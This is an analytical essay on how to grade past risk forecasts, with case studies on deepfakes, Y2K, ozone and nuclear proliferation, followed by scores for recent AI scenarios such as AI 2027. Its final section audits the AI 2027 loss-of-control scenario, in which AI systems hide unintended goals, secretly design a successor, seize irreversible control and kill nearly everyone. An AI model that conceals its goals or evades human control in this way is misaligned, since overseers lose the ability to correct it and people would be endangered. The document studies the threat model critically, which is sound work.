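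The bet was still open in 2021, when Rees (in *Wagering on catastrophe*) and Pinker discussed whether it was time to name a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected Rees to pay and thought this would be the wrong result. He also reported that Rees was uneasy about finding a "villain" because it could worsen relations between the US and China. Rees therefore had a reason to prefer that the question stay unsettled, even though settling it could have won him the bet.

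The two men had agreed on the size and date of the harm, but not on who would judge its cause or what would happen if the cause stayed unknown. They could have named a panel and agreed to cancel the bet if the panel couldn't decide by, for example, 2025. An assessor can still score the part of the prediction about terrorism, since there is no serious evidence that terrorists caused the pandemic. But while the cause is unknown, the assessor can't score the part about an accident or explain why the harm "did not come".

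### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

People clearly had the means to make election deepfakes. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice. The magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1 (Poynter, 2024). Earlier that month, the World Economic Forum had named misinformation as the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and many commentators expected a flood of such fakes.

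The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every case in *WIRED*'s list of AI-made political content from 2024 elections around the world. The researchers asked what the AI was used for in each case and what similar content would have cost without it. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI, for example by ordinary editing. The researchers concluded that the main problem is people's demand for misinformation. The security expert Schneier agreed in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, because people often share political material to show which side they are on.

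Schneier told Poynter that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the American campaign, one claiming that immigrants were eating people's pets and the other about the government's response to two hurricanes. The people spreading these stories already had an audience that wanted to believe them, so a convincing video would have added little.

Prevention may have helped, but it is a weaker explanation. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the stunt. A jury later acquitted him of the charges. The threat of punishment may have deterred a few imitators, but it can't explain why the most successful liars didn't need the technology.

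The researchers had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so in this study they were partly judging their own prediction, although *WIRED* had chosen the cases. A list of known fakes also leaves out any that fooled everyone, and the number of fakes doesn't measure their effect. Another researcher told Poynter that deepfakes did seem effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

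A later case came closer to what people had feared. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. We can't tell from a landslide what the same video would do in a close election, and the tools have improved since 2024. The diagnosis that deepfakes were available but offered little advantage applies to the elections studied so far, and may not hold for future ones.

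### The excuse that fits every failure

Anyone who predicts a disaster "unless we act" can claim to be right whatever happens. If the disaster comes, the prediction was correct, and if it doesn't, the warning worked. To find out whether the excuse is justified, the assessor needs evidence that would look different if the threat had never been serious. In odds form:

odds after = odds before × P(quiet | real threat) / P(quiet | exaggerated threat)

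When a predicted harm does not appear, the threat may have been real but averted by precautions, or it may have been exaggerated. Where everyone took precautions, no harm would be expected under either explanation, so the absence of harm hardly changes the odds between them. A place that took no precautions is much more informative. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that the threat was real, and thinks that such a place would escape harm 20% of the time if the threat was real and 95% of the time if it was exaggerated. If the place does escape harm, the probability that the threat was real falls to about 17%.

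But precautions can also protect people who didn't take them. If that raises the 20% to 70%, the same quiet outcome lowers the probability only to about 42%. Much of the argument about the year 2000 computer problem is over how much this protection helped those who hadn't prepared.

### Who repaired their computers before 2000

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had done this to save expensive memory and rarely expected their programs to be in use for so long. In the late 1990s experts warned of failures in payrolls, banks, power stations and lifts, and some people expected civilisation to collapse. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on repairs and preparations at about $100 billion. On 1 January 2000 there were hundreds of reported faults but no serious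 disruption.

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to stay away from the country around New Year. Nothing much went wrong there, or in the many small American businesses that had done little to prepare. Quiggin had said publicly in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. By contrast, the Senate committee, which thought the American effort was justified, admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising".

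Spending figures complicate the comparison. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had coordinated national efforts, published an index of spending adjusted for the number of computer systems in each country. It ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, with similar results everywhere. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that the index used telephone lines as a stand-in for computer systems, and gives figures of $195 per line for the US, $97 for Italy and $38 for Venezuela. Italy therefore made a substantial effort, spending about half as much per line as the US.

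Those figures cover only 1999, however, and the US had started years earlier. Dividing the $100 billion total by America's 172 million lines gives about $580 per line, six times Italy's figure for 1999. Late starters, though, got far more for their money. Repairing a line of code in business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few cents by the end, because programmers had developed automatic tools. Suppliers had also corrected products that they sold everywhere, and early starters had found out which equipment didn't need checking. Italy could therefore have done a similar amount of repair work for a fraction of the American price.

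Quiggin has two good replies. If the danger lay in old software, less advanced countries should have suffered most. If it was possible to wait and copy other people's repairs, Australia could also have done so instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. But the second reply is about who should have paid, since someone had to develop the tools first.

Tests on unrepaired machines avoid these difficulties because they show directly what would have happened. Thomas, who had led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the problem, lists several. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants, the security system locked everyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear plant's computers shut down the reactor when they failed to recognise the date. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. These striking cases were picked from thousands of tests, so they can't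 show how common serious faults were. Figures from the food company Kraft are more useful. About 10% of its 832 industrial controllers used dates, and 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a fault.

The Senate committee reported that, after more testing, the predicted failure rate for chips inside equipment such as lifts and power stations fell from 2–3% in early 1999 to 0.001% late that year. The earlier figure was at least 2,000 times too high. The most frightening part of the scenario depended on those chips failing, and it did not happen mainly because the flaw was so rare, regardless of any repairs.

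Repairs to ordinary software did prevent some real harm. An uncorrected system used in nine British hospitals calculated pregnant women's dates of birth wrongly from January 2000, and more than 150 women received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome. A health visitor noticed the problem only when an unusual number of babies were born with the condition. But most faults were much easier to spot and correct. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of American companies said they had already had date-related failures, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

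The warnings seem to have identified the mechanism correctly but greatly overstated the harm. Repairs to critical systems were worthwhile, but many others could have waited until something broke. Nobody carried out a serious evaluation, so it is unclear how much money was wasted. Reports of faults were also incomplete. The committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in some of them. Its chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said that people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* 25 years later that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

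### A world without the Montreal Protocol

The case that action prevented the harm is much stronger for the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer. Sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks the gases apart and releases chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out these gases.

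All countries share one ozone layer, so researchers can't compare a place that regulated ozone-depleting gases with one that didn't. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) used a computer model instead in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. NASA's *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer* describes their two simulations, one of the world with regulation, which scientists can check against measurements, and one of a "world avoided" without it. In the second, production of the gases grew by 3% a year, and the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065, compared with 1980.

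The two-thirds figure depends heavily on that growth rate, which is an adoption assumption like the ones behind the Bitcoin projections. At 3% a year, production in 2065 would be ten times as high as in 1987, but at 1.5% it would be only about three times. Companies and consumers might also have cut back without a treaty, as the US had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. *It's official*, a review of the paper on a geology blog, points out that the model also left out some of the chemical effects of stronger ultraviolet light lower in the atmosphere, and the effect on sea temperatures of the extra CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

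The treaty clearly prevented serious harm, even if nobody can say exactly how much. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so even constant production would have kept raising chlorine levels for a long time. Scientists had tested the mechanism in laboratories and watched the damage begin before governments acted. Afterwards, the gases declined as expected, as Paul Newman, the model's lead author, told a conference covered in Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. Factories in eastern China provided an accidental test when they began making a banned CFC again after about 2012. Monitoring stations detected that the gas was declining more slowly, and the decline sped up again after a crackdown.

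### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also saw a possibility that a president in the 1970s would face 25. This was a conditional warning more than a forecast, because he said "may" and added "unless we are successful", referring to talks on a nuclear test ban treaty. By 1975, six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel probably had weapons too. Fifty years after the news conference, Michael Mosettig of PBS NewsHour counted nine nuclear nations.

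As a candidate in 1960, Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a "nuclear capacity" by 1964 (quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). If he meant weapons, the correct number was five. The usual explanation is that treaties worked, and Scientific American's *JFK, nuclear weapons and the 1963 Peace Speech* credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with deterring new nuclear states, but Kennedy's numbers already looked too high before that treaty existed.

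Extending the early trend helps to separate the explanations. Four countries had tested a bomb in the 18 years to 1963, or about one every four and a half years. At that pace there would have been about seven nuclear states in 1975, almost exactly the actual number, so no treaty is needed to explain why there weren't 15 or 20. The same pace gives about 15 by 2013, well above the actual nine, so something slowed the spread later.

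Treaties and pressure from allies probably partly explain why fewer countries built nuclear weapons than predicted. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. But most countries with the industry to build a bomb never made a serious attempt, often because an ally already protected them or because they had no enemy that would justify the cost. Tetlock's study found that specialists who looked at such motives were fairly good at predicting which countries would go nuclear.

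Comparing members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members doesn't settle whether the treaty restrained its members or they didn't want nuclear weapons anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test, but a government that wants a bomb has an obvious reason to stay out. The treaty may also have weakened the desire for weapons by reassuring countries that their neighbours weren't building them, so the two explanations overlap.

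| Case | Diagnosis | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Capability never arrived | No working device, and a revised design that doesn't need replication | Someone may still build one |
| Biological or nuclear terrorism by 2013 | Few had the means, and hardly any of them used it | Failed attempts, and an F for biological preparedness | How many groups had the skill, and whether anyone foiled a serious plot |
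| Biological disaster by 2020 | Undecided | Covid-19 reached the size in the bet | Where the virus came from |
| Election deepfakes in 2024 | Available, but little better than older tricks | 78 known cases | Undetected fakes, and better tools since |
| Year 2000: chips in equipment | The flaw was very rare | Late tests cut the predicted failure rate to 0.001% | How representative the tests were |
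| Year 2000: ordinary software | Repairs prevented some harm, but the warnings exaggerated its size | Clock tests, and calm where people did little | How far early repairs protected late starters |
| Ozone loss | Prevention worked | Tested mechanism, falling CFC levels and a model of the alternative | How fast production would have grown |
| 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | The warning overestimated the pace, and restraint mattered more later | About seven states in 1975, as the earlier pace implied | How much of the later slowdown is due to treaties |

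## How AI scenarios written from 2021 to 2025 have scored

By December 2026, enough of the dates in three widely read AI scenarios have passed for people to grade them. The three are Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (August 2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) and *AI 2027* (April 2025), which Kokotajlo wrote with four others. Graders have found more of the scenarios' claims right or on schedule than in most of the older collections, but the claims now due were made only a few years ahead, and the most alarming ones are not due yet.

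### Writing the future one year at a time

Kokotajlo began with the AI of 2021 and wrote what he thought a plausible 2022 would look like. He then treated that year as if it had happened, wrote 2023, and carried on to 2026. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he never expected every detail to come true. To predict the technology, he kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can become a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself while it works on an answer, and several such programs can share a job and check one another's work. Kokotajlo called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now build them as teams of AI agents.

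Each year in such a story depends on the years before it, so mistakes should accumulate. In 2025 an outside reader picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and graded them:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** | **54%** |

The grader's totals are 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but the yearly rows add up to 9 and 7. The share does fall, though 2022 has only nine claims, so one different verdict would move that year's figure by 11 percentage points.

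The grader used the scale that Arb Research had applied to the science fiction writers. Each claim gets 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, and multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score. A difficulty of 2 means that experts already agreed, and 3 means that the claim was speculative but in line with a trend. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness. Dividing smartness by correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned points, which is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Isaac Asimov (2.50 divided by 0.82). Kokotajlo was right more often than Asimov, but on somewhat easier claims, and he was predicting up to about three years ahead, compared with an average of 36 years for Asimov.

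The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Some claims were too vague to settle. For example, the scenario being graded predicted that hype about chatbots would fade in 2024 because most people who would enjoy one would already have one. The grader considered this one of the least accurate claims, but another reader thought it was exactly right.

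### Right about agents, wrong about propaganda

The interview covers the remaining years. Kokotajlo had written that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run for longer before answering, and that AI assistants would finally arrive in 2026. He and Collier think these predictions held up. His claim that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup the cost of training, which he put at over $100 million, also held up. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $2 billion by the end of that year. He was, if anything, too cautious about adoption. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and now puts the number in the billions.

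Some events came earlier than he expected. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025, as Astral Codex Ten noted. He correctly predicted when companies would turn language models into agents, but he thought they would do it by training the models on games such as Diplomacy. They Instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

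Kokotajlo's worst misses concerned politics and factories. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to grow so much that American liberals and conservatives would be using separate internets by 2026. Some platforms do cater to one side, but nothing like that split occurred. He suspects that he extrapolated from 2021, when technology companies seemed to be moderating content in favour of the left, and that the companies then stopped. He isn't sure how wrong he was about propaganda, since people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. The study of election deepfakes suggests a simpler explanation, that AI added little to older tricks.

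He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 because the industry would have built many new factories. The factories were late, and the shortage got worse. Collier asked whether people who are right about software tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo disagreed, noting that he had also predicted there would be no self-driving cars. Chip factories are only one case, so they don't settle the question. But the outside grader had a related impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society, and the larger studies of old forecasts found something similar.

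### How AI 2027 came out at 65%

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) use the same method with more care. They say they wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each later period in turn, and then threw the draft away and started again. They also state that their goal is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge the scenario by its numbers.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part in February 2026. For each measured quantity they estimated a pace, which in its simplest form is:

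pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took to reach it

If the scenario reaches some level of revenue in four months and real companies need eight, the pace is 0.5. The main results were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
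| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | | | 0.17 |
| Computing power | | | Mostly on pace |

The scenario had SWE-bench starting at 72%, so the score had risen by 2.5 points when it should have risen by 13.

The 0.17 mostly reflects a revised estimate of the starting point rather than slow progress. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone believes AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predicts 1.6 times within a year. A year later the figure is 1.35, so it has risen by a sixth of the predicted amount. But if better evidence shows that the starting figure was really 1.1, the speed-up grew by 0.25, close to the predicted 0.3. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised their starting estimate down in this way but scored themselves against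 the original one. The speed-up is also hard to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, developers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, whereas in a later survey the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding output.

To get a single figure, they averaged within each category and then took the mean or median of the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference arises because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Suppose those seven ran at 0.9, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, ran at 0.6:

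- Counting predictions: (7 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.6) / 15 = 0.74
- Counting categories: (0.9 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.66

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the second method because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. Their argument is reasonable, and the method also gave them the less flattering score. The later figure of about 75% came from a preliminary look in July 2026 at newer data and matches the February figure for individual predictions only by coincidence.

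They also turned the pace into dates. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI progress from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 to 33 months become 32 to 51, which gives a range of late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the range is August 2027 to December 2028. Both ranges assume a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their February dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

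Some of the descriptive claims they marked as on schedule took little foresight. They admit that a long passage on how companies train their models was already true when they published it. The scenario clearly overestimated the top company's lead, putting it at three to nine months. They now think the best American companies were at most two months apart.

An outside reader in Hamburg has tracked 53 claims from the scenario. About a year after publication, the reader counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The reader also wrote that most of the claims about capabilities were running late, which seems inconsistent with marking only four "behind", though some of the late ones are presumably counted as "emerging". Several security claims had come true early, the reader found. In the scenario, an AI becomes a formidable hacker in early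 2027, but about a year before then Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws.

### Two curves for one time horizon

The time horizon has the widest range of grades in the table. To estimate it, METR gives an AI system many tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have done or whose length someone has estimated. It then fits a curve to the share of tasks that the system completes:

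P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon at 50% success, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter than h. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8.

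The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a model that extended this trend. The model forecasts when an AI will be able to do any coding that a top company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply, according to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. By early 2026, the measured 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model. The graph that the team first published contained an error and showed a much faster rise, and the measured horizon was growing at 0.66 times that pace.

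The commenter tdko (2025) noticed the gap in August 2025. The published line reached four hours by the end of the year, nearly ten times GPT-5's result, which tdko took as strong evidence against the forecast. This was a fair criticism of the graph, but not of the model behind it. The 0.66 figure is therefore the right one for grading what readers saw in 2025, while 1.04 is better for deciding whether to trust the model.

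METR also changed its set of test tasks in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. It had previously estimated a doubling time of seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. With the revised tasks, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the recent rate at a doubling every 3.6 months, or about ten times a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted for the new tasks before calculating the 1.04.

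The measurements are also very noisy now. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they would take a person. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress, so this one measurement can't show whether AI is on the scenario's schedule or half a year behind it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

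### From behind schedule to ahead of it

Kokotajlo and Lifland's view of their own scenario changed a great deal during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) thought that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows how long a horizon such an AI would need. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

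Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7), which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, even with their most aggressive model.

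The measure with the worst grade in February had become the main reason to think the scenario was too slow. Part of this change is real progress, and part comes from replacing the authors' own guess with METR's. METR's estimate is also imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times, which the same conversion turns into 1.2 to 2.4 times from AI. At the bottom of that range, reality would probably be behind the scenario again. The estimate also covers only one company, and outsiders can't check it fully because METR had to redact some of the evidence at Anthropic's request.

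### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that the scenario is far ahead of what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI on their own staff's tasks, and compares them with the horizons that *AI 2027* and other forecasts imply. Some of his comparisons rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one number that can be converted into a METR-style horizon. These are his ratios at 80% success:

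| Horizon compared with the companies' own | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| ECI-based estimate for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| *AI 2027* | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI-based estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The last estimate is 26.7 hours, so Naam must put the real horizon at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts required.

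The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task, which is enough for a rough check with METR's formula, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two bands:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
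| Success without help, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure and hardly grew, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, in line with METR's trend. Both comparisons are correct, yet they give opposite impressions of the pace. The 50% figure for October is more reliable because it lies at the edge of the range the data cover, while the 80% horizon requires extending the curve down to tasks a tenth as long. As the agents improved, researchers may also have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

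One of the three replies Naam records to his argument is that ECI might not be the ideal measure. A different measure could change the ratios in the first and last rows of his table, but not those for *AI 2027*, whose horizons come from the scenario itself.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he examined. If the horizon doubles every four months, one 33 times as long amounts to a lead of about 20 months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo had put the gap between the top companies at two months or less.

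The remaining reply is that some tasks may be impossible. A benchmark's designers can remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would rise from 16 to about 34 minutes. If 30% were, it would rise to about 78 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but the ECI-based estimate for the same models is over six hours.

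A better explanation is that AI has different time horizons for different kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to score, and real research usually isn't. Even among benchmarks, horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a ratio of 33 between two kinds of work is not unusual. Naam's figures therefore show that a scenario's forecast of METR's horizon can score well without AI being able to do a researcher's job on the scenario's schedule.

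AI could still be speeding up research, though, because people can check an agent's work and redo what it got wrong. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. The person then spends an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, on each task, which is about one and a half times as fast even though the agent fails more than half the time. The early stages of *AI 2027* depend on that kind of speed-up, and only the later stages depend on agents working reliably without help.

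The scenario's horizon forecast can be tested again at the end of December 2026. The central path that gave the grade of 1.04 puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. If Naam's figure of 26.7 hours for September is right and the horizon doubles every four months, the actual horizon will be a little over 50 hours, about five months behind that path.

### "Situational Awareness" after two years

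Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and that governments should treat the leading companies' secrets as a matter of national security. A scorecard from mid-2026 grades eight of his predictions:

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
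| Effective computing power grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and faster than predicted |
| Open models fade, and secret methods give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Not due |
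| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Not due |

The second verdict has some separate support. The tenfold annual growth, which Aschenbrenner split evenly between more computing power and better algorithms, is close to the 10.7-fold a year in the review of Cotra's biological anchors model.

The "Wrong" verdict is the most debatable. By mid-2026 the best open models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, were about three to six months behind the leaders and far cheaper. Aschenbrenner was right if we read him as claiming only that the very best models would stay secret. The grader used the broader reading because the essay's case for protecting the companies' secrets depends on it. One reader replied that open models were much further behind and that investors clearly believed in a lasting lead.

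Aschenbrenner also got no credit for revenue on the scorecard. His rough projection was about $100 billion a year, and the most generous count in March 2026 was about $60 billion. But by Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion by July.

The scorecard's author disclosed that Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, did a substantial part of the research and drafting. The author chose the framing, reviewed the sources and took responsibility for the verdicts, and also runs the website that the scorecard promotes. Using AI is no reason to dismiss the verdicts, but the evidence for the first one includes a coding score by another Claude model, so another grader should at least check that verdict against the original sources. In its favour, the scorecard states in advance what would change a verdict. For instance, the verdict on open models goes back to "open" if the gap exceeds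 18 months for two consecutive model generations.

### Grading one's own forecast

Authors have some advantages as graders because they know which sentences they meant as predictions and what they meant by them. Lifland and Kokotajlo also published every prediction and verdict in a spreadsheet, chose the less flattering average and admitted the error in their graph. But they decided which quantities to count and where each one started, and the table of results shows how much such choices matter. The outside gradings are not fully independent, because the grader of the 2021 scenario consulted Lifland and the Hamburg tracker uses the authors' own grades as one of its reference points.

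People went back to "What 2026 Looks Like" largely because it seemed to have come true, and nobody has collected the other AI stories of 2021 to check their accuracy. Its score of 19 right out of 35 is therefore weaker evidence of Kokotajlo's judgement than it appears. *AI 2027* is a better test because it was famous before anyone could know how it would turn out.

However, *AI 2027* has hardly been tested yet. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly describes better agents, more revenue and bigger data centres, which many people who doubt its ending also expected. Someone who gives the ending a 20% chance might think that the events of 2025 had a 60% chance of going roughly as described if the scenario's view of AI is right, and a 50% chance if AI will progress more gradually. The good grades should then raise their 20% only to about 23%. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development should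 count for more, because the two views differ more on whether this will happen.

Kokotajlo accepts much of this. When Collier asked how much his earlier success should make her believe *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The newer scenario covers fewer years but more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion, for which there is no past trend to extend. In February 2026, he and Lifland guessed that it would still be hard at the end of the year to be confident whether that explosion would begin in 2027. Nine months later they thought it probably would.

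## Applying the checks to current AI risk scenarios

The intelligence explosion that Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect in 2027 is in the part of *AI 2027* that nobody can grade yet. An assessor can still audit that part by putting the results of all the checks in a one-page table with a row for each claim. The columns list the claim, its date, the base rate or measured trend, the other claims it depends on, the people who must adopt or do something, the likely response if the danger becomes visible, and an observation that would count against the claim. The assessor should fill in the last column early, for the same reason that a resolution rule is set before the outcome is known.

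### The worksheet for loss of control

In the story, AI replaces the programmers at a fictional company called OpenBrain in March 2027. By September, the company's AI systems do research better than the best humans, have goals the company did not intend, and are secretly designing a successor to serve those goals. A memo about this leaks in October, and a small committee of executives and officials has to choose between slowing down and carrying on. In the ending where it carries on, AI becomes superintelligent by the end of the year and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

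| Claim | Date (and at 75% of the pace) | Base rate or trend | Depends on | Who must adopt or act | Likely response | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces a leading company's programmers | March 2027 (October 2027) | Rising trend | Growth in computing power | One company | Rivals copy it | Agents still fail a third of day-long tasks at the end of 2027 |
| AI replaces its researchers, and progress becomes many times faster | September 2027 (June 2028) | Rising trend, hard to measure | The first claim, and enough computing power for experiments | One company | Calls for a slowdown | Progress is no faster in 2028 than in 2026 |
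| That AI has harmful goals and hides them | September 2027 (June 2028) | Wide range; lesser incidents only | Training methods, and time for safety work | Nobody has to choose it | More monitoring | Tests that reliably find goals planted on purpose find none in such an AI |
| People keep it running despite warning signs | October 2027 (August 2028) | Wide range; a few short pauses | How clear the signs are, and how close rivals are | A few executives and officials, any of whom may object | A pause, a law or a treaty | A leading company stops for months at a real cost |
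| It takes control that people can't take back | 2030 (early 2032) | No past cases | All of the above | Many people must give AI access, or fail to keep it out | Shutdown and isolation | Prepared defenders keep beating AI agents as the agents improve |

Kokotajlo and colleagues admit they have no good reference class. They compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, and call superhuman AI an even larger departure from past cases. But there are measurable trends for the first two claims.

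### Dating the explosion

At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 44 months (33 / 0.75), and superintelligence would arrive in about December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo said it could come as late as mid-2030, because they used the lower figure of 65% and expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The simple sum assumes that the pace measured so far will continue. By December 2026, 20 months have passed, and at 75% they have covered 15 months of the story. That leaves 18. If the pace from now on is k, the total in months is:

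T = 20 + 18/k

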